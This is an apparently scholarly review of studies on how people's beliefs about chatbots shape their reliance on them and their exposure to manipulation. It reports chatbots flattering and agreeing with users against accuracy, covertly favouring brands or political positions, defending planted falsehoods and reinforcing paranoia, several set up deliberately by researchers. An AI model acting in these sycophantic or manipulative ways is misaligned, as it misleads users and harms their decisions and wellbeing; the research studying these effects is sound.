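If a student first guesses 1,000, sees advice of 2,000 and settles on 1,600, the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully.

Explanations and the chance to interact both increased the weight students gave the advice, one of the researchers reports in In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*. The students gave it more weight than their own first estimates, whereas people in older studies of advice usually favoured their own judgement. The students gave it less weight when there were signs in the explanation that the advice might be poor.

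The researchers assigned the explanations and the button, so the effects of those two are causal. The theory of machine is an interpretation of those effects. An explanation might change what a student believes about how ChatGPT reaches its estimates, or it might just make one number look sensible. The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether reliance is good or bad, because moving towards ChatGPT's number is a mistake only if that number is worse than the student's own.

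### Beliefs that could lead people to rely too little

Researchers have done much less work on who turns down good help from a chatbot. People seem likely to do this if they believe that chatbots only copy, cannot reason, or are always unreliable.

The effect of each belief depends on the task. Someone who thinks a chatbot only copies might not bring it a new problem, such as a fault in their spreadsheet, because there would be nothing to copy. The same person might trust it too much on a historical date, assuming it copied the date from somewhere reliable. A belief that chatbots cannot reason would discourage people from using them for maths or planning, but not for polishing a letter. Only the belief that chatbots are always unreliable discourages use for every task.

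All three beliefs do more harm as models improve. Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right and ignores a chatbot that would have got 80. They might miss 30 corrections and avoid 10 errors the chatbot would have introduced. If a newer model gets 95 right, they might miss 37 corrections and avoid only two errors. The belief may have been a fair summary when they formed it, but someone who has stopped using chatbots, like the pessimists Dreyfuss and Raux described, doesn't see the newer model's answers.

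Published explanations can also be out of date. In-Mind says that algorithms often struggle with causal relationships and moral reasoning, citing works from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

No experiment appears to have given people one of these three beliefs and then measured how much correct help they rejected. A few studies count errors of both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report little about what the users believed.

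In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered factual questions with the help of ChatGPT. Their final answer matched ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where that answer was correct and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident after accepting a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as after accepting a right one (5.97). Under-reliance was therefore rare in this group, and over-reliance was common. However, the numbers are small, and agreement includes cases in which people would have given the same answer without ChatGPT.

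*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), by contrast, concludes that the students it studied did not over-rely on ChatGPT. In 46 of 315 conversations (14.6%), students working on quiz problems ignored a correct suggestion from ChatGPT and got the problem wrong. The paper reports that this happened more often than following an incorrect suggestion.

That conclusion goes too far, because these are counts, not rates. If ChatGPT was usually right, students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The count also depends on what qualifies as bad advice. In another 46 conversations, students followed a correct but irrelevant suggestion and got the problem wrong. In 66, students followed correct guidance and still reached the wrong answer, which is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance.

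Students may have ignored correct suggestions because they distrusted ChatGPT, didn't understand the suggestion, or wanted to do the work themselves, and the counts don't show which. Other research shows that people sometimes resist good advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though it was substantially more accurate than people, and explanations did not solve the problem. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a study suggesting that doctors also resist ChatGPT's reasoning even when it is right.

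People also avoid chatbots for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI thought it more capable but were less inclined to use it. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' study, who rarely used AI to write, worried about privacy and sounding inauthentic. One reported feeling "like a fraud" when using it. Telling such a person that models have improved would not address the objection. They may not be making a mistake, since someone who wants a letter to be their own work may gain nothing from a better one written by a machine.

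To measure how much help the strongest sceptics miss out on, researchers would have to let people choose whether to open the chatbot at all. They would also need to know what the chatbot would have answered to each question.

### Confident wording and other surface cues

Perhaps beliefs about how chatbots work hardly affect reliance, and people respond instead to how an answer sounds. A fluent, confident answer could persuade both someone who thinks the chatbot looks things up and someone who knows it predicts text.

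Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how an AI's wording affected reliance among people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's reply ("I think it's…"). They chose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. Because they never saw the answer itself, they had to decide mostly from the wording and their existing beliefs about AI.

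The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o's strongly confident answers on a standard test were wrong. They multiplied the two figures to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident wrong answer.

| Language | People relied on confident wording | GPT-4o was wrong when confident | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
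| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough guide, because the questions people saw were not the ones GPT-4o answered, and newer models will have different error rates. The differences between languages are more informative. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but the same bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is a normal part of polite Japanese and listeners learn less from it. The extra hedging may therefore not make people more careful.

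This is good evidence that wording itself affects reliance, because people's reliance changed when they switched languages, but their theories of how chatbots work presumably didn't. Rathi and colleagues acknowledge that people's picture of the model might shift between languages, but they did not ask about it.

People rely even more on plain statements ("The answer is…") than on emphatic ones, so the cue seems to be whether the chatbot expresses doubt, rather than confidence as such. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that phrases like "I'm not sure, but" make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, though the effect depends on the exact phrase. It also reports that explanations raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

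Simply having an answer available may also affect reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid to be accurate.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to stand by it if challenged. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers then used software to group similar stretches of activity and checked whether people's reliance on the false information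 differed between these groups.

| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summarising an article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Read the task first, then edited particular words |
| Ranking equipment | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |

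These are correlations, and some are nearly true by definition, since pasting a whole paragraph that contains a planted error puts the error in the answer. The time limit may also have pushed people to copy, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot.

Nine people in the ranking task paused, apparently in doubt, and then questioned the chatbot, as in "But there is no air on the moon?", but they still over-relied on it. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". People like this noticed a problem, so they were not assuming that the chatbot must be right, but they took the problem back to the chatbot, which had been set up to defend its error. Believing that chatbots make mistakes is of limited use to someone who has no other way of checking.

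Liu and colleagues suggest that the fluent, authoritative style of a chatbot's answers reduces scrutiny, but they did not vary the style. They also report no measure of what people thought the chatbot was doing, so the study can't compare the effects of surface cues with those of folk theories.

People's theories about chatbots and the cues in chatbots' answers could both explain reliance, since each may affect the other. A theory may affect which cues a person notices. For example, people who watched Chen and colleagues' video portraying language models as machines became warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Cues may also affect theories. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, and fluent answers may be one reason people think it is intelligent.

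### Which of these results show cause

To show that a belief causes reliance, researchers must change the belief and keep the chatbot the same, but most of the experiments changed something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What it says about beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rismani and colleagues | Explanation of how the assistant works | Flawed suggestions accepted, errors left in | Causal, but small and with uneven groups |
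| Chen and colleagues | Video about LLMs | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Causal, with little change overall |
| Rebholz and colleagues | Explanations and a button to request more | Weight given to advice | Causal for the explanations, but not for beliefs |
| Rathi and colleagues | Wording and language of the reply | Choice to rely or look it up | Causal for wording, with beliefs unmeasured |
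| Tully and colleagues | Tasks, in one study, but never literacy | Willingness to use AI | Correlation with literacy |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing relevant to beliefs | Actions and false information kept | None, since beliefs were unmeasured |

The evidence for surface cues is therefore stronger than the evidence for beliefs about the mechanism, partly because wording is much easier to vary than beliefs. Researchers can simply replace "I think it's" with "It's definitely", but a nine-minute video raised people's scores only from about one correct answer to two. If a lesson barely changes what people believe, a null result is weak evidence that the belief doesn't matter.

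## Whether folk theories protect people from manipulation

Users can often catch a chatbot's errors by checking its answers. Checking helps less when someone has set up the chatbot to steer them, because true statements can mislead by leaving out the other side. Users then have to suspect that someone is trying to influence them, not only that the chatbot might be wrong, and their folk theory of chatbots may make that suspicion more or less likely.

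Manipulation is influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons the person could assess. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mattress to buy. If it suggests the wrong size because it misread the question, that is an error. If it openly argues for one brand and gives its reasons, that is persuasion. If it favours a brand because the maker paid it to, but doesn't disclose this, that is manipulation, even if the mattress is good. The chatbot doesn't need intentions of its own, because the aim can belong to the company that runs it.

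Open persuasion can be very effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information quickly, since coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. This somewhat complicates the definition of manipulation, because people can assess each reason in principle, but perhaps not as fast as an AI supplies them.

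### What people notice in a manipulative reply

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 scenarios based on real incidents. In each scenario, participants read two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative tactic and one without, and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. The interviewers had not told them that one reply always contained a tactic.

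Participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, ranging from 2 to 11. Most spotted clear breaches of social rules, such as a chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor (29 of 34). Fewer noticed behaviour that resembled ordinary helpfulness. The table shows three of the tactics and how many people preferred the manipulative reply even after recognising it.

| Tactic | Scenario | Noticed it | Recognised it but preferred it |
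| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring brands | Adds products for sale to advice about bedroom lighting | 31 of 34 | 1 of 31 |
| Flattery | Gives the user an inflated estimate of their IQ | 17 of 34 | 8 of 25 |
| Hiding its sources | Summarises an article that is behind a paywall | 15 of 34 | 10 of 19 |

The paper also reports an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which doesn't match an average of 7.5 out of 11 (68%). The higher figure may include people who recognised a tactic only after the interviewer described it. That would also explain why the last column lists 25 people for flattery when only 17 noticed it.

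Some participants missed a tactic because they expected chatbots to be polite, agreeable and long-winded. Others cared only whether the reply contained the answer. One participant, who gave her own understanding of AI the lowest rating, said of the IQ estimate that she would "immediately assume that the AI is right". Across the whole group, though, self-rated AI literacy was not clearly associated with noticing the tactics. Experience of a particular tactic seemed to help more. A participant who had seen ChatGPT give links that didn't match their descriptions quickly recognised a list of invented references.

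Manipulation was easier to notice in the interviews than it would be in everyday use, because participants were given a neutral reply for comparison. One participant found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. She felt deceived only after reading the neutral reply, which advised the user to talk to a doctor.

### Who people blame, and whether they resist

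Participants mainly blamed the manipulative replies on the company, the model or the user, in proportions that varied by scenario. For the fake counsellor, 22 people blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six people blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

How people interpreted a tactic seemed to matter more than whether they recognised it. Those who thought a reply served someone else's goals tended to become distrustful or angry, and some planned a response, such as telling the chatbot they didn't want to buy anything. Those who saw the same behaviour as courtesy, entertainment or convenience often accepted it. People preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18.4%) in which they recognised the tactic. One person said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

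People who saw a harmful design behind a reply did not always have a way to resist it. One participant who objected to a politically slanted answer thought that users could not change the model and that "the only thing I can do is not use it".

The paper also connects these reactions to folk theories. Some participants thought the system was trying to persuade them, some insisted it was only predicting text, and others denied it had feelings but still described it as if it cared. The researchers suggest that people who believe the system has intentions may become less wary, as they might with a person, while people who believe it has none may resist influence but miss subtle cues.

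The first suggestion fits the interviews poorly, since the people who saw an intention behind a reply were often the ones who resisted it. The kind of intention probably matters, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people trusted a chatbot more after hearing that it cared and less after hearing that it was manipulative. The second suggestion is more plausible, because believing that a chatbot "only predicts text" gives a user no reason to ask who wrote its instructions or what they wanted.

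Neither suggestion has been properly tested. Participants said which reply they would prefer in an imagined situation, but the researchers did not measure whether a manipulative reply changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, arises partly from training on human raters' preferences. People tend to like answers that support what they already think, so the training can reward agreement along with helpfulness. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this a proxy failure in *Technological folie à deux*, because approval is used as a proxy for users' long-term interests, but users can approve of answers that don't serve those interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable, and attributed the problem to a new training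 signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophancy is a borderline case of manipulation. It may have no hidden aim, since nobody has to intend it, but it exploits a weakness when a chatbot's approval persuades users in place of reasons.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested how an agreeable chatbot affects people who are still learning a subject. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions that another model had identified. The researchers instructed only the agreeable one to support the student's beliefs.

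| | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the possible improvement that students achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of time spent over-relying on unhelpful answers | 47% | 3% |

The 5% improvement was not reliably different from zero. Students asked each chatbot a similar number of mistaken questions and relied on each about as often, so the difference came from how the chatbots responded to the mistakes. The gap probably overstates the harm from sycophancy in ordinary use, because the model that identified the misconceptions had access to the solutions, whereas a normal chatbot would have to find the student's mistakes without them.

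Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference related to agreeableness. Another 5 noticed something else, such as the formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they thought the corrective one offered more alternative ideas.

Several students blamed themselves for the agreeable chatbot's behaviour. One thought they had done worse because their questions were uninformed, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had not asked open-ended questions. Some of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees similarly blamed false output on a "bad prompt". This explanation is partly true because prompts affect replies, but it directs attention away from the chatbot.

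Students who knew about sycophancy in general did not always recognise it in the experiment. When asked about chatbots they used in real life, twelve students described inconsistent answers that seemed designed to agree with the user, but only four of them were among the seven who had identified sycophancy in the experiment. Recognising it did not always protect them either. One of the seven had spent several turns trying to fix irrelevant code from the agreeable chatbot, and explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

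People may also be able to resist sycophancy without recognising it. The agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, although they were no more likely to notice that it was agreeable. They may have had habits that helped, such as asking for other options. With 24 people, this finding is tentative.

### Feedback loops with delusional beliefs

A chatbot's agreement could do more harm when the user's belief is a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues propose that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's apparent beliefs. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user takes this as outside confirmation and writes with more conviction. The chatbot's next reply then builds on those stronger messages. The researchers compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a condition in which two people share and reinforce the same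 delusion.

This account is documented mainly through individual cases. The media have reported suicides, an attempted homicide and delusional thinking in which chatbot use appeared to play a part. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at UK clinics. These cases show that delusions and intensive chatbot use can occur together, but someone who is becoming unwell may also turn to a chatbot more, and the researchers acknowledge that a cause is difficult to infer.

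The researchers also ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a model's replies can adapt to a suspicious user in unhelpful ways. It is weak evidence of how a person would respond, because no people took part and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

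The claims that the loop operates in real users and that it can bring on or prolong illness are therefore still hypotheses. The suggestion that some people are at special risk is also a hypothesis, based on other evidence, such as findings that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little information and that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated.

A folk theory could affect how easily a user is manipulated because it determines how much weight they give the chatbot's agreement. Someone who sees a chatbot as an objective outsider has reason to treat its agreement as confirmation, while someone who knows that each reply builds on the conversation so far has reason to discount it. It is unknown whether that knowledge would help a person in the middle of a delusion. There is also little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people more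 open to its influence.

### Warnings that explain and warnings that don't

One way to give people a protective theory is to explain why AI-generated text can mislead. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, compared such a warning with a bare disclaimer. They used ChatGPT to write an article supporting trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Participants read it, then rated how much they agreed with related claims and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

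The first experiment had 603 participants. Before the article, one group read a warning that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims, and another read a passage praising AI. A third group saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. It also tested debunking, a short note after the article that described its evidence as largely incorrect and criticized the theory.

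| What readers saw besides the article | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage praising AI | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Bare disclaimer | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Warning with an explanation | Lower | No reliable change |
| Debunking | No reliable change | Lower |
| Warning and debunking | Lower | Lower, and no longer detectable |

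The explanation changed people's theory of AI but did not reliably keep them from being misled by the article. The warning in the second experiment even described the article's tactic, in which AI tools invent statistics, quotes and studies and attribute them to a fake expert. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers became more sceptical but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. This fits the evidence that knowing a subject may protect people better than knowing about AI.

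The warning may still have had a small effect. In the second experiment, its reduction of the article's influence was fairly close to statistical significance (p = .071), and its effect did not differ reliably from that of debunking. It is also hard to compare the warning with the disclaimer, because the warning came before the article and the disclaimer after it. Participants read a fixed text, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that answers objections.

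The article influenced readers equally whether the byline was ChatGPT or a human author. Readers evidently did not dismiss an argument just because they thought an AI had written it.

### Knowing that it is an AI

A simpler protective belief is that one is talking to a machine. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) varied this belief while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the messages. Their 554 participants in the US and UK disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. The chatbot tried to talk them out of the theory in three rounds of debate. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while the researchers told others it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group discussed the fire department with the chatbot instead.

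Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points out of 100 when people thought the chatbot was a person and by about 7 when they knew it was an AI. It rose by about 1 point in the control group. The chatbot's success therefore did not depend on people seeing it as an AI. The researchers had expected the AI label to help because, by the machine heuristic, people might see an AI as neutral and feel less need to defend themselves. Participants instead thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

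Knowing that the chatbot was an AI roughly halved its influence on people. This resistance did not benefit them, because the chatbot was arguing against a conspiracy theory. The size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group under the human label. They also note that an earlier experiment with a similar design, on conspiracy theories in general, found that the label made no meaningful difference.

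In other studies, believing their partner was an AI made people easier to influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. They believed their partner was either an AI or another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against their view. People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought their partner was an AI.

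Tomaino traces this to a folk theory. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in its code. They therefore saw little point in arguing, which left them with fewer counterarguments. The belief that a chatbot's position is fixed is often wrong, since sycophantic chatbots back down too easily. The belief that it cannot hold an opinion is much closer to what Lin and other experts think, but it did not protect people.

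The two sets of experiments may disagree because their topics differ. People who distrust a vaccine have a position to defend and may resent a machine that argues against it, whereas few people care much about when others exercise. Ballot and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the labels in how much people reported arguing back. Reminding people that they are talking to an AI is therefore not a dependable way to help them resist influence, because the effect seems to vary with what they think an AI is like and how much they care about the subject.

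### Lifelike features and a sexist stereotype

A chatbot's design can also affect how believable a claim seems without adding any reasons for it. *Stereo-Typing*, a conference poster by Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment with 990 people in which a chatbot presented the stereotype that men are better than women at maths. Women believed it more when an animation made the chatbot appear to be typing.

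In *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype*, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) report two further experiments with 2,065 US adults. Politically conservative women thought an unsupported sexist stereotype was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men showed no such effect. A later version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 people. In the last experiment, liberal women showed an indirect effect for a different stereotype, which they were more inclined to believe.

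The proposed explanation is that lifelike features make a chatbot seem more like it has a mind, which makes it seem more trustworthy and its claims more believable. The experiments randomly varied these features, so the effect on belief is causal. The roles of perceived mind and trust are less certain, because the evidence for them comes from correlations among people's ratings.

These results differ from those of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who found that a more human-like chatbot gained no extra trust in a money game. Lifelike design may matter mainly when the listener already half believes a claim. If so, population averages would hide the effect. The effect also appeared only in certain groups, so other researchers need to confirm it. It is still relevant to manipulation, because a typing animation is not evidence about anyone's maths ability.

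### Recognising bias without resisting it

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether knowledge of AI weakens a chatbot's hidden influence. The researchers asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on little-known political topics and to divide a city budget between four services, with help from GPT-3.5. Without telling participants, they had instructed some versions of the chatbot to favor liberal or conservative views.

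The biased versions changed how people allocated the budget, including people from the opposing party. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats took an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one took 6.6% away from public safety and gave 5% more to education.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that people who knew more about AI were less susceptible to the chatbot's bias, but the evidence for this is thin. They measured knowledge only by asking participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. One result, for Democrats' opinions on conservative topics, was clearly significant, and two of the budget results were marginal. The researchers describe AI knowledge as a control variable. This can show whether people who knew more shifted differently overall, but showing that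 the bias affected them less requires a test of how knowledge and bias interact. The researchers call the findings "hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive".

Noticing the bias made no significant difference. About 54% of the people who had used a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from noticing. Some people may have noticed the bias only when the researchers asked about it, after they had made their decisions.

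Recognising the bias was not enough, perhaps partly because the bias lay in what the chatbots emphasised. The biased chatbots used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one, such as appeals to values, but the conservative one talked more about safety and veterans, and the liberal one more about fairness and welfare. A user who realises that an answer leans one way still has to work out what it left out, which is hard on an unfamiliar topic. In the opinion task, 81% of people began by asking what the topic was, much as they might use a search engine.

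Learning to spot manipulative techniques may not be enough. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people one of three assistants to help with financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to resolve a conflict. One assistant served the user's interests, another had a hidden aim, and the third had both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative assistants swayed people's choices, and the one without the tactics could be just as effective. A user who watched only for known tricks might miss an assistant that recommended the wrong option for undisclosed reasons.

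### How much hidden influence adds up to

Fisher's and Sabour's participants made a decision immediately after consulting a chatbot about it, when hidden influence is most likely to work. In ordinary use, conversations are more scattered. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

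| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Many users may have met few of its arguments, because an economic policy may seldom come up when someone is asking for recipes or help with an email. The smaller effect therefore does not show that people recognized the manipulation. A chatbot that people consult about the thing its owner wants to influence, such as a purchase, could have a larger effect.

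People in the open conversation also changed their minds, even though the chatbot's aim was visible. They may have accepted good arguments rather than failed to resist manipulation. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation, and argue that experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracies.
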